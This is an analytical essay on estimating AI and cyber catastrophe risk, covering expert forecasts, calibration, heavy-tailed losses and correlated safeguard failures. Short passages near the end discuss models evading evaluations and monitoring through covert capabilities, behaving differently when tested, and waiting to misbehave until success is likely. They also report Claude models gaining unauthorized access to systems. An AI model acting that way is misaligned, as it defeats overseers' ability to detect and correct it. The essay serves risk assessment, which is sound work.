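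When the researchers asked directly for the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, the experts' median was 41% with the AI capability, 3.5 times their median without it. The superforecasters' median tripled to 15%. Assuming such a worm would cause $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, the researchers calculated that the experts' answers without the AI capability implied expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year, and the superforecasters' about $1 billion. Both are reasonably close to the historical average of roughly $650 million a year from 2009 to 2025, when WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

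Another direct question, which asked for the probability that total worm damage in 2026 would fall within each of several ranges, gave a very different result. The researchers calculated the expected damage from the answers, and even without the AI capability it was about ten times the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti consider implausible. Part of the excess comes from the highest range. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds at least $1 billion a year to the expected damage. A respondent could easily write 0.1% to mean "almost impossible" without intending to add that much.

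This weakens the case for asking experts to estimate the total directly, because their answers can depend heavily on how researchers ask. But it doesn't show that splitting the risk into factors is more accurate. In this case, the researchers could use the historical record to help decide which answers to trust, and most AI catastrophes have no such record.

Halstead and Righetti describe their results as order-of-magnitude guides. Their comparison with past worms tests only the baseline, and the forecasts for 2026 will be difficult to score whether or not a major worm appears that year, because they depend on conditions that have not been met. The baseline forecasts assume that AI stopped improving, which it did not. The other forecasts assume a specific study result and an AI system without safeguards, and the researchers judged that this condition had not been met when they wrote the report.

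Another of their forecasts, of when AI would reach the specified capability, already looks too late. The median expert expected 2031, and the median superforecaster 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, the researchers wrote that both dates "now appear conservative" and that a Mythos-level model without safeguards might already qualify. The damage estimates don't depend on a benchmark, so they won't become useless if AI gets a perfect score on one. But finding out whether a particular system meets the condition would require a long trial with human hackers.

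### Broad bands and attackers' costs

Other researchers have tried less detailed approaches. Murray and colleagues describe how Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method best known from nuclear power, to AI. Analysts work out how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, then estimate

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

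They choose probability bands that each cover one or more orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities. They then combine a scenario's likelihood with its severity to place it on a ten-level risk scale.

The bands improve on Anthropic's verbal ratings because each has defined odds, and they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. But multiplying three tenfold bands still produces a thousandfold range, as it did with three "low" ratings. The method also allows so many scenarios that Murray and colleagues call the choice "potentially overwhelming". Saturated benchmarks are less of a problem because the method doesn't rely on any particular benchmark. However, nobody appears to have compared its risk levels with later harm.

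Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measured the resources attackers need rather than their chances of success. They used more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks to choose typical attacks, asked experts which steps use at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. This shows defenders where AI helps attackers most, and researchers can test a reduction by timing people with and without AI. It doesn't give an expected loss because it doesn't estimate how many more attacks criminals would launch if each took fewer resources.

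Righetti has made conditional estimates for biological attacks, similar to those in the worm report. According to Murray and colleagues, he estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Biological attacks are so rare that past data give little more than an upper limit on the baseline rate. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, twenty years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every seven years.

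## How accurate expert judgement is as an input

When incident records don't provide a number they need, cyber and AI risk modellers ask specialists to estimate it. Specialists can misjudge when AI will gain a capability, how much harm the capability will cause, or how uncertain they should be. Scoring them on questions with known answers can reveal errors in timing and ranges that are too narrow, but it rarely reveals errors in estimates of harm, because nobody can observe the same year with and without the AI.

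### Ranges that are too narrow

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews earlier research and reports that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value, the ranges typically do so only 30% to 60% of the time. Many of the experiments asked students about subjects they knew little about, such as how long elephants are pregnant. But professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management did no better on questions about their own fields. Their 90% or 95% ranges contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time.

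McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students 20 questions about the technology industry and 20 about the students' university, so each group was expert on half the questions. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. A risk modeller who consults experts can therefore expect more accurate best guesses, but not more reliable ranges.

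Ranges that are too narrow also understate the average loss. In the FAIR example of stolen customer records, the mean cost of $616,000 assumed that the analyst's range would cover the cost of 90% of thefts. If the range covered only 70%, a lognormal distribution with the same median would have a mean of $3.4 million. If it covered only 50%, the mean would be $161 million, which is probably more than the company could lose, so an analyst who corrected the range would also have to reconsider the distribution.

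Asking experts for estimates in a different way can reduce their overconfidence. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then stated how confident they were in the range. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than usual. SaferAI asked the human experts in its ransomware study for the same four things.

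*A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined about 5,000 expert ranges for quantities whose true values later became known, and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. Analysts therefore can't correct for overconfidence by widening every range by the same amount.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method for testing experts before relying on them. Experts first answer about ten "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

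The analyst measures the gap between these expected shares, pᵢ, and the observed shares, sᵢ, as I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by chance. For N questions, it is P(χ² ≥ 2NI), where χ² has three degrees of freedom. The table shows the scores of two invented experts on ten questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
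|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower part of the range | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Upper part of the range | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the range | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.014 |

The overconfident expert's hit rate of 50% is typical of those found in the earlier research. Experts could protect their calibration scores by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also scores how informative each expert is. This score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a broad reference distribution. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. If the overconfident expert in the table were twice as informative as the careful one and both passed the cut-off, the careful expert would still get 96% of the weight.

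*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts failed this test at the 5% level. If all of them were calibrated, only about one in twenty would fail.

Analysts seldom learn the true values of the quantities they asked experts to estimate, so they test the weights on the seed questions instead. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues added more recent studies.

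Performance weighting did better than equal weighting overall because its forecasts were about twice as informative. They were slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 on the questions held back for testing, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An analyst whose main worry is overconfidence may therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke invented the method and helped write both evaluations. Others have found weaker results. Colson and Cooke describe a test by Robert Clemen that removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the test to 40.

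Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's record look four times as good, so the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and this forecast is then scored against the removed tail. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the results comes from this bias.

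Experts' scores on ten seed questions may depend more on the questions than on the experts' skill. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that calibration varied less between experts than between questions, and concluded that choosing experts by seed questions may help little. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were only chance by randomly reassigning answers within each panel. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, when chance would produce about two or three such studies. Experts do seem to differ in skill, but a short test may not identify the best one. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven experts could each get anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which 13 questions were used to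 set the weights.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts is worthwhile. Cooke (2015), in a reply of the same title, objected that they had ignored extensive public data on expert performance. Even without performance weights, the method of combining answers matters. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Cooke and colleagues recommend averaging the probabilities instead, which gives a forecast that covers most of the range from 0 to 11 and preserves the disagreement.

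AI risk modellers could take seed questions from cyber incident records or recent capability tests. A good score on these questions would be a reason to trust an expert's ranges for similar quantities, but little reason to trust their estimate of how much a new AI system would increase the number of epidemics.

### What calibration training achieves

FAIR analysts often train on general knowledge questions before they estimate losses. In The Open Group's exercise, for example, they choose between betting on their own range and betting on a wheel. Douglas Hubbard, whose firm has trained more than a thousand people, reports that 80% of them achieve perfect calibration on such questions after a few hours. A short test is weak evidence of perfect calibration, because someone whose 90% ranges contained the right answer only 70% of the time would have a 38% chance of getting at least eight right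 on a ten-question test.

Independent studies of calibration training have had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced their overconfidence. But in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found that giving participants feedback on their scores did not improve calibration in two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants. They note that the training methods that work usually involve intensive sessions with experienced instructors.

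Calibration skills learned in training may also fail to carry over to an expert's own field. In an experiment on petroleum engineering, feedback improved people's calibration on general questions, but only a little of the benefit transferred to questions about petroleum. The same may be true of cyber losses, and no published comparison shows that trained FAIR analysts forecast their companies' losses better than untrained ones. Training is cheap enough to be worth trying, but a calibration certificate can't replace a record of past forecasts.

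### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held a tournament in 2022, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened.

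| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in AI made all four results more likely, so they were far from independent. They therefore favour the domain experts over the superforecasters by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give. Across all the questions that each group answered in its own field, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate.

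Adjusting all the forecasts for a tendency to underestimate technology would not have worked either, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it was more accurate than the trend rule.

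Readers can't use these scores to decide whose catastrophe estimates to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI.

### The biological risk study

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, either by accident or in an attack. They also estimated how that chance would change under 13 scenarios about AI capabilities and several about safeguards. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The table gives the median expert's answers for the main scenarios.

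| Scenario | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include keeping the strongest models' weights private and preventing users from getting round restrictions. By these estimates, the safeguards and screening together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the influenza capability adds. Nobody had tried these policies in a world with that capability, so the estimated reduction needs checking as much as the estimated increase does.

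The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched it. The experts in Halstead and Righetti's worm survey made a similar mistake about hacking.

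A timing error of this kind can make the baseline too low even if the expert is right about everything else. The baseline should be an average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability, their estimates imply at most a 20% chance that the capability arrives by the stated date, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. When the capability arrives, that forecaster should raise the overall estimate to about 1.5% without changing any belief about biology. Group medians don't have to match the weighted average exactly.

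Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, after the o3 result was public. This panel's median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels contained different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the lower figure suggests that the 1.5% partly reflected how the first survey asked about a hypothetical. Forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%.

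### A laboratory trial

The later panel also forecast the results of an experiment that measured one link between AI capabilities and harm. In the trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. Three core tasks, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, represented the main steps in making a virus. The table shows the percentage of novices that each group of forecasters expected to complete all three, by median forecast, and the percentage who did.

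| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With 153 participants, the actual percentages correspond to about five people succeeding without AI and four with it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, as the median forecaster expected, about 21 people in that group would have succeeded, and a result as low as four would have been extremely unlikely. But the trial provides much weaker evidence about the relative benefit of AI. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which includes the ratio of about 2.3 implied by the forecasts.

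Parry and colleagues rank the virologists as the least accurate group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The ranking is also based on forecasts of the success rates themselves, while the relative effect of AI matters more for estimating uplift. The virologists were closer than the superforecasters on that effect. Their median forecasts implied that AI would multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' implied a doubling.

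Learning the results changed the panel's risk estimates only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 kept their original estimate. The small change could be reasonable, because AI will improve before 2028 and laboratory skill is only one obstacle to an attack. The forecasters also agreed more closely afterwards, but they had seen each other's answers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

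Hypothetical results had a larger effect. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. Before the real trial, the median forecaster had expected 27% to succeed with AI and put the risk at 0.3%. The hypothetical assumed a larger gap between the two groups, which may explain part of the difference. Imagining a striking result may also make its consequences seem more likely.

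AI helped novices much more in tests on computers than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. Their average score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. A novice can evidently get a correct answer from AI and still fail to keep cells alive, so an expert who bases a risk estimate on a written test may overestimate AI's effect on harm.

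In these studies, forecasters predicted that AI would reach high test scores later than it did, and that it would help novices in the laboratory more than it did. The first error lowers a risk estimate and the second raises it, so an estimate could be about right by luck. The laboratory result applies only to models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much stronger. The panel expected 7% of novices to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Further trials could check these forecasts.

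### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Experts can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine-learning researchers who made forecasts for METR expected AI to save nearly 40% of the time.

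The estimated slowdown did not reappear in a larger experiment that METR started in August 2025. Programmers returning from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These mistaken impressions still matter for risk reports because Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about how much its models speed up their work. Measuring AI's effect on speed has also become harder. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers in METR's later experiment said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so METR considered its new estimates too low.

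## Why rare, large losses defeat precise figures

Even with accurate inputs, an analyst can produce a figure more exact than the evidence allows. The main sources of this false precision are extrapolating from ordinary losses to extreme ones, treating linked safeguards as independent, ignoring the chance that the argument is wrong, and relying on outdated frequencies.

### Heavy tails

A loss distribution has a heavy tail if rare, very large losses make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, or power law, in which

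P(X > x) = (x/x₀)^(−α)

for every loss x above a minimum x₀. The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. If α is 2, it is a hundred times as rare.

The mean loss is the area under the exceedance curve, x₀ + ∫(x/x₀)^(−α) dx, integrated from x₀ upwards. If α is greater than 1, this equals αx₀/(α − 1). If α is 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million add as much to the mean as losses between $10 million and $100 million. Every further tenfold step adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. If α is less than 1, each step adds more than the one before. The variance is finite only if α is greater than 2, because it depends on the mean of X², which contains the integral of 2x·P(X > x). That integrand shrinks in proportion to x^(1−α), which is too slow for a finite total when α is 2 or less.

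Actual losses are limited by how much there is to lose, but when α is 1 or less, the mean depends heavily on the upper limit the analyst chooses. If x₀ is $1 million and α is 0.7, capping losses at $1 billion gives a mean of $24 million, while capping them at $100 billion gives $103 million. The average of past losses isn't stable either. With the same α, and losses well below the cap, ten times as many incidents would typically multiply the average loss by about 2.7.

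Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail of data breach sizes is. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010) studied the number of personal records lost in each breach and estimated that α was stable at about 0.7. With Spencer Wheatley, they later analysed breaches from 2000 to 2015 and found a heavier tail, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, up to a maximum breach size of about 200 million records. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest (2016) found that breach sizes followed a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean and variance. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over a decade.

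These studies measure breaches in records rather than money. If the cost of a breach were proportional to the number of records, α would also be 0.7 for costs. If cost grew with the square root of the number of records, α would be 1.4 for costs, and the mean cost would be finite. Agreement on the distribution of records would therefore not be enough to determine how heavy the tail of costs is.

The choice of tail matters even when distributions are the same for most losses. In the FAIR example of stolen customer records, 5% of thefts cost more than $2.4 million. The table compares three possible tails for those thefts and leaves the other 95% unchanged.

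| Tail above $2.4 million | Mean cost of a theft | Chance that a theft costs over $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, as in the example | $616,000 | 1 in 58,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.4 | $756,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Power law, α = 0.7 | Infinite | 1 in 280 |

A company with records of 100 thefts would have only about five in the tail. An estimate of α has a standard error of roughly α divided by the square root of the number of tail losses, or about 0.6 if α is 1.4, so the company couldn't tell from its own records whether the mean was finite.

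An analyst who is sure that the distribution is lognormal still has to estimate sigma, the measure of its spread. Raising sigma from 1.5 to 2 leaves the median theft at $200,000 but multiplies the mean by e^((2² − 1.5²)/2), or 2.4. The expected annual loss rises from $246,000 to $591,000, and the 99% value-at-risk rises from $4.0 million to $10.4 million. An expert could easily estimate sigma as 1.5 when it is really 2, because the resulting 90% range would still contain the cost of 78% of thefts.

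### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often rely on several layers of safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers and a log review that catches what the filter misses. If each layer fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail on one attempt in 10,000. But if a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that disables both, that cause alone makes both fail on one attempt in 1,000. Adding the independent failures gives 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, about eleven times the estimate that assumes full independence.

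Reliability engineers call the shared fraction β. If two layers each fail with probability q, both fail with a probability of about βq + ((1 − β)q)². The table shows how β affects the probability that two or three layers all fail when each fails 1% of the time.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers all fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
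| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When β is 10%, adding a third layer with the same weakness barely reduces risk, but an analyst who assumed the layers fail independently would estimate a hundredfold reduction.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind. Constantin reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors had access to its models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging for 133 million exchanges, so nothing reached reviewers. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

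A count of incidents is also less informative when the incidents share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If the four were independent, the 90% confidence interval for the expected number of incidents in a similar period would run from 1.4 to 9.2, a factor of about seven. If an analyst instead treats the misconfiguration as a single event, the interval for the expected number of such events runs from 0.05 to 4.7, a factor of more than ninety.

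Much of Anthropic's August risk report depends on the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities. If the claim is wrong, Anthropic's tests and its monitoring could fail together, because a model that could hide its aims from one could probably hide them from the other.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has covert capabilities. If it does, the tests and the monitoring each have a 50% chance of missing serious misalignment. If it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is then 4.4%, and multiplying the two rates gives a 0.19% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 0.05 × 0.5² + 0.95 × 0.02² = 1.3%, almost seven times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the model has covert capabilities, so Anthropic would learn more by investigating that case than by measuring either safeguard more exactly under ordinary conditions.

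The evidence that models lack covert capabilities has the same weakness. According to thezvi, Anthropic relies on evaluations in which its models did poorly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. He points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize an evaluation and behave differently, though he finds some of the other evidence reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

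### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the analyst's figure. If the analyst refined the calculation and got 10⁻⁹ instead, the total would hardly change. The correction matters mainly for very small risks. It would lower an estimate of 10% only to 9.9%.

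A 1% chance of a flaw is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They consider this a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, since many never lead to a retraction.

The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out radioactive heating, which physicists did not yet know about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model. They expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15, and fallout killed a fisherman. Ord and colleagues give an example of a calculation error: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and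 another expected metric ones.

Longer arguments are more likely to contain a flaw. In 1999, physicists calculated that a particle collider in New York State had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would imply a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. The corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion was correct despite the flaw.

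Some risk estimates are far lower than confidence in any argument could justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at an Oxford conference, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of an error in the reasoning would be dozens of orders of magnitude larger.

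The hardest part of the identity to estimate is P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed. In the one-in-a-million example, raising this risk from 1% to 10% would make the total risk one in a thousand, and lowering it to 0.01% would make the total two in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that they have little idea what value to use, so they work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the chance of a flawed safety argument were one in 10,000, P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument.

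That judgement is debatable for a particle collider, because a physicist who found a flaw in the safety argument might still think a disaster extremely unlikely. P(X|¬A) is the probability a reader would assign to disaster without the argument, and readers disagree about it much more for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If a developer's safety argument had a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk without it were 1%, the total risk would be at least 0.1%, however small the developer's own estimate.

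Anthropic made a verbal adjustment of this kind in August, when it moved from "very low" to "low". thezvi would have made the same change even if he accepted all of the company's claims. With the identity, Anthropic could state the size of the adjustment and the reason for it.

A second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. It added that if black holes didn't evaporate, cosmic rays would also have created dangerous ones in dense stars, yet such stars have survived. If two independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the total probability in the one-in-a-million example would fall from 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

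Reviewers who use the developer's own evidence are less independent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working this way can find errors of reasoning but are unlikely to discover facts that the company overlooked. After finding the failure on its feedback platforms, Anthropic wrote of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

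### Frequencies that expire

Past frequencies are a good guide only while conditions stay similar. Lopez and colleagues expect any dataset of cyber incidents to become obsolete soon because cyber risk changes so quickly. AI systems also change quickly. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with faster doubling towards the end of that period.

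Suppose the frequency of some kind of attack also doubled every seven months. An analyst who averaged the past three years would underestimate next year's frequency by a factor of seven. Using only the past year would reduce the error to a factor of 3.3, but the analyst would have fewer incidents to count. Attacks may grow more slowly than AI abilities, but the analyst would still have to estimate their growth rate from the same few incidents.

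AI can change several factors in a risk model at once, as in SaferAI's ransomware scenario. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

Safeguards can also change what attackers do. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the company's reasons for expecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to become harder to protect. Stricter customer checks and defences against copying a model through its outputs make those routes harder to use, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive. An analyst who estimated the frequency of theft attempts from the period before these safeguards would underestimate it, even though the safeguards had worked.

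Change can also be abrupt. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its August report. thezvi shares the concern and suggests one way it could happen. A model that understood the consequences of getting caught might not misbehave until it expected to succeed, which could be long after it gained the ability. Months without an incident would then be much weaker evidence of safety than if misbehaviour occurred at a steady rate.

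Developers may also lose the ability to measure how much their models' capabilities have increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

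### Wide intervals and stress scenarios

A defender of quantification can reply that these problems discredit only single figures, not all numerical estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk managers often have only imprecise, contested expert probabilities and must use them when they can't avoid a choice. An analyst can give a range for α, add a shared cause to the simulation, include a term for the chance that the argument is flawed, and set a date for revising the estimate.

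Lopez and colleagues created an artificial database of cyber insurance claims whose parameters users can adjust as conditions change. They also propose stress scenarios, in which analysts assume a disaster, such as an attack on a cloud provider, and calculate the resulting losses regardless of its probability.

The reply works well for dependence. Once an analyst has identified a shared cause, the simulation needs only one more variable, as in the example of covert capabilities. It works less well for heavy tails, because using a range of values for α can still leave the expected loss infinite. This happens, for example, if an analyst gives a 90% chance that α is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 0.7. The chance of exceeding any particular loss is still usable. For a loss 1,000 times the minimum, it is 0.9 × 1,000⁻² + 0.1 × 1,000^(−0.7), or about one in 1,300. The analyst should therefore report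 such probabilities and leave out the expected loss, unless the loss has a well-supported upper limit.

Wide intervals are least adequate when the argument behind an estimate may be wrong. Ord and colleagues warn that even the most pessimistic inputs to a model are useless if the model leaves out the relevant process. They add that no argument can fully account for its own possible failure, because doing so would require a further argument, so someone has to add that uncertainty by judgement. In the one-in-a-million example, letting P(X|¬A), the probability of the event if the argument is wrong, range from 0.01% to 10% gives a total between two in a million and one in a thousand. This 500-fold range is frustrating, but it is better supported than 10⁻⁶ and more informative than "very low".

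Stress scenarios depend on somebody thinking of the right disaster. NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, a scenario that few of its victims would have chosen to test. thezvi raises a related objection to Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe. He argues that a company that explains how it has dealt with eight listed threats has shown little about other threats, unless the eight resemble a "held out test set", meaning cases that its staff did not have in mind when they designed the safeguards. Anthropic could get closer to such a test by having outsiders write new scenarios after its safeguards were in place.

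## How laboratory verdicts compare with later evidence

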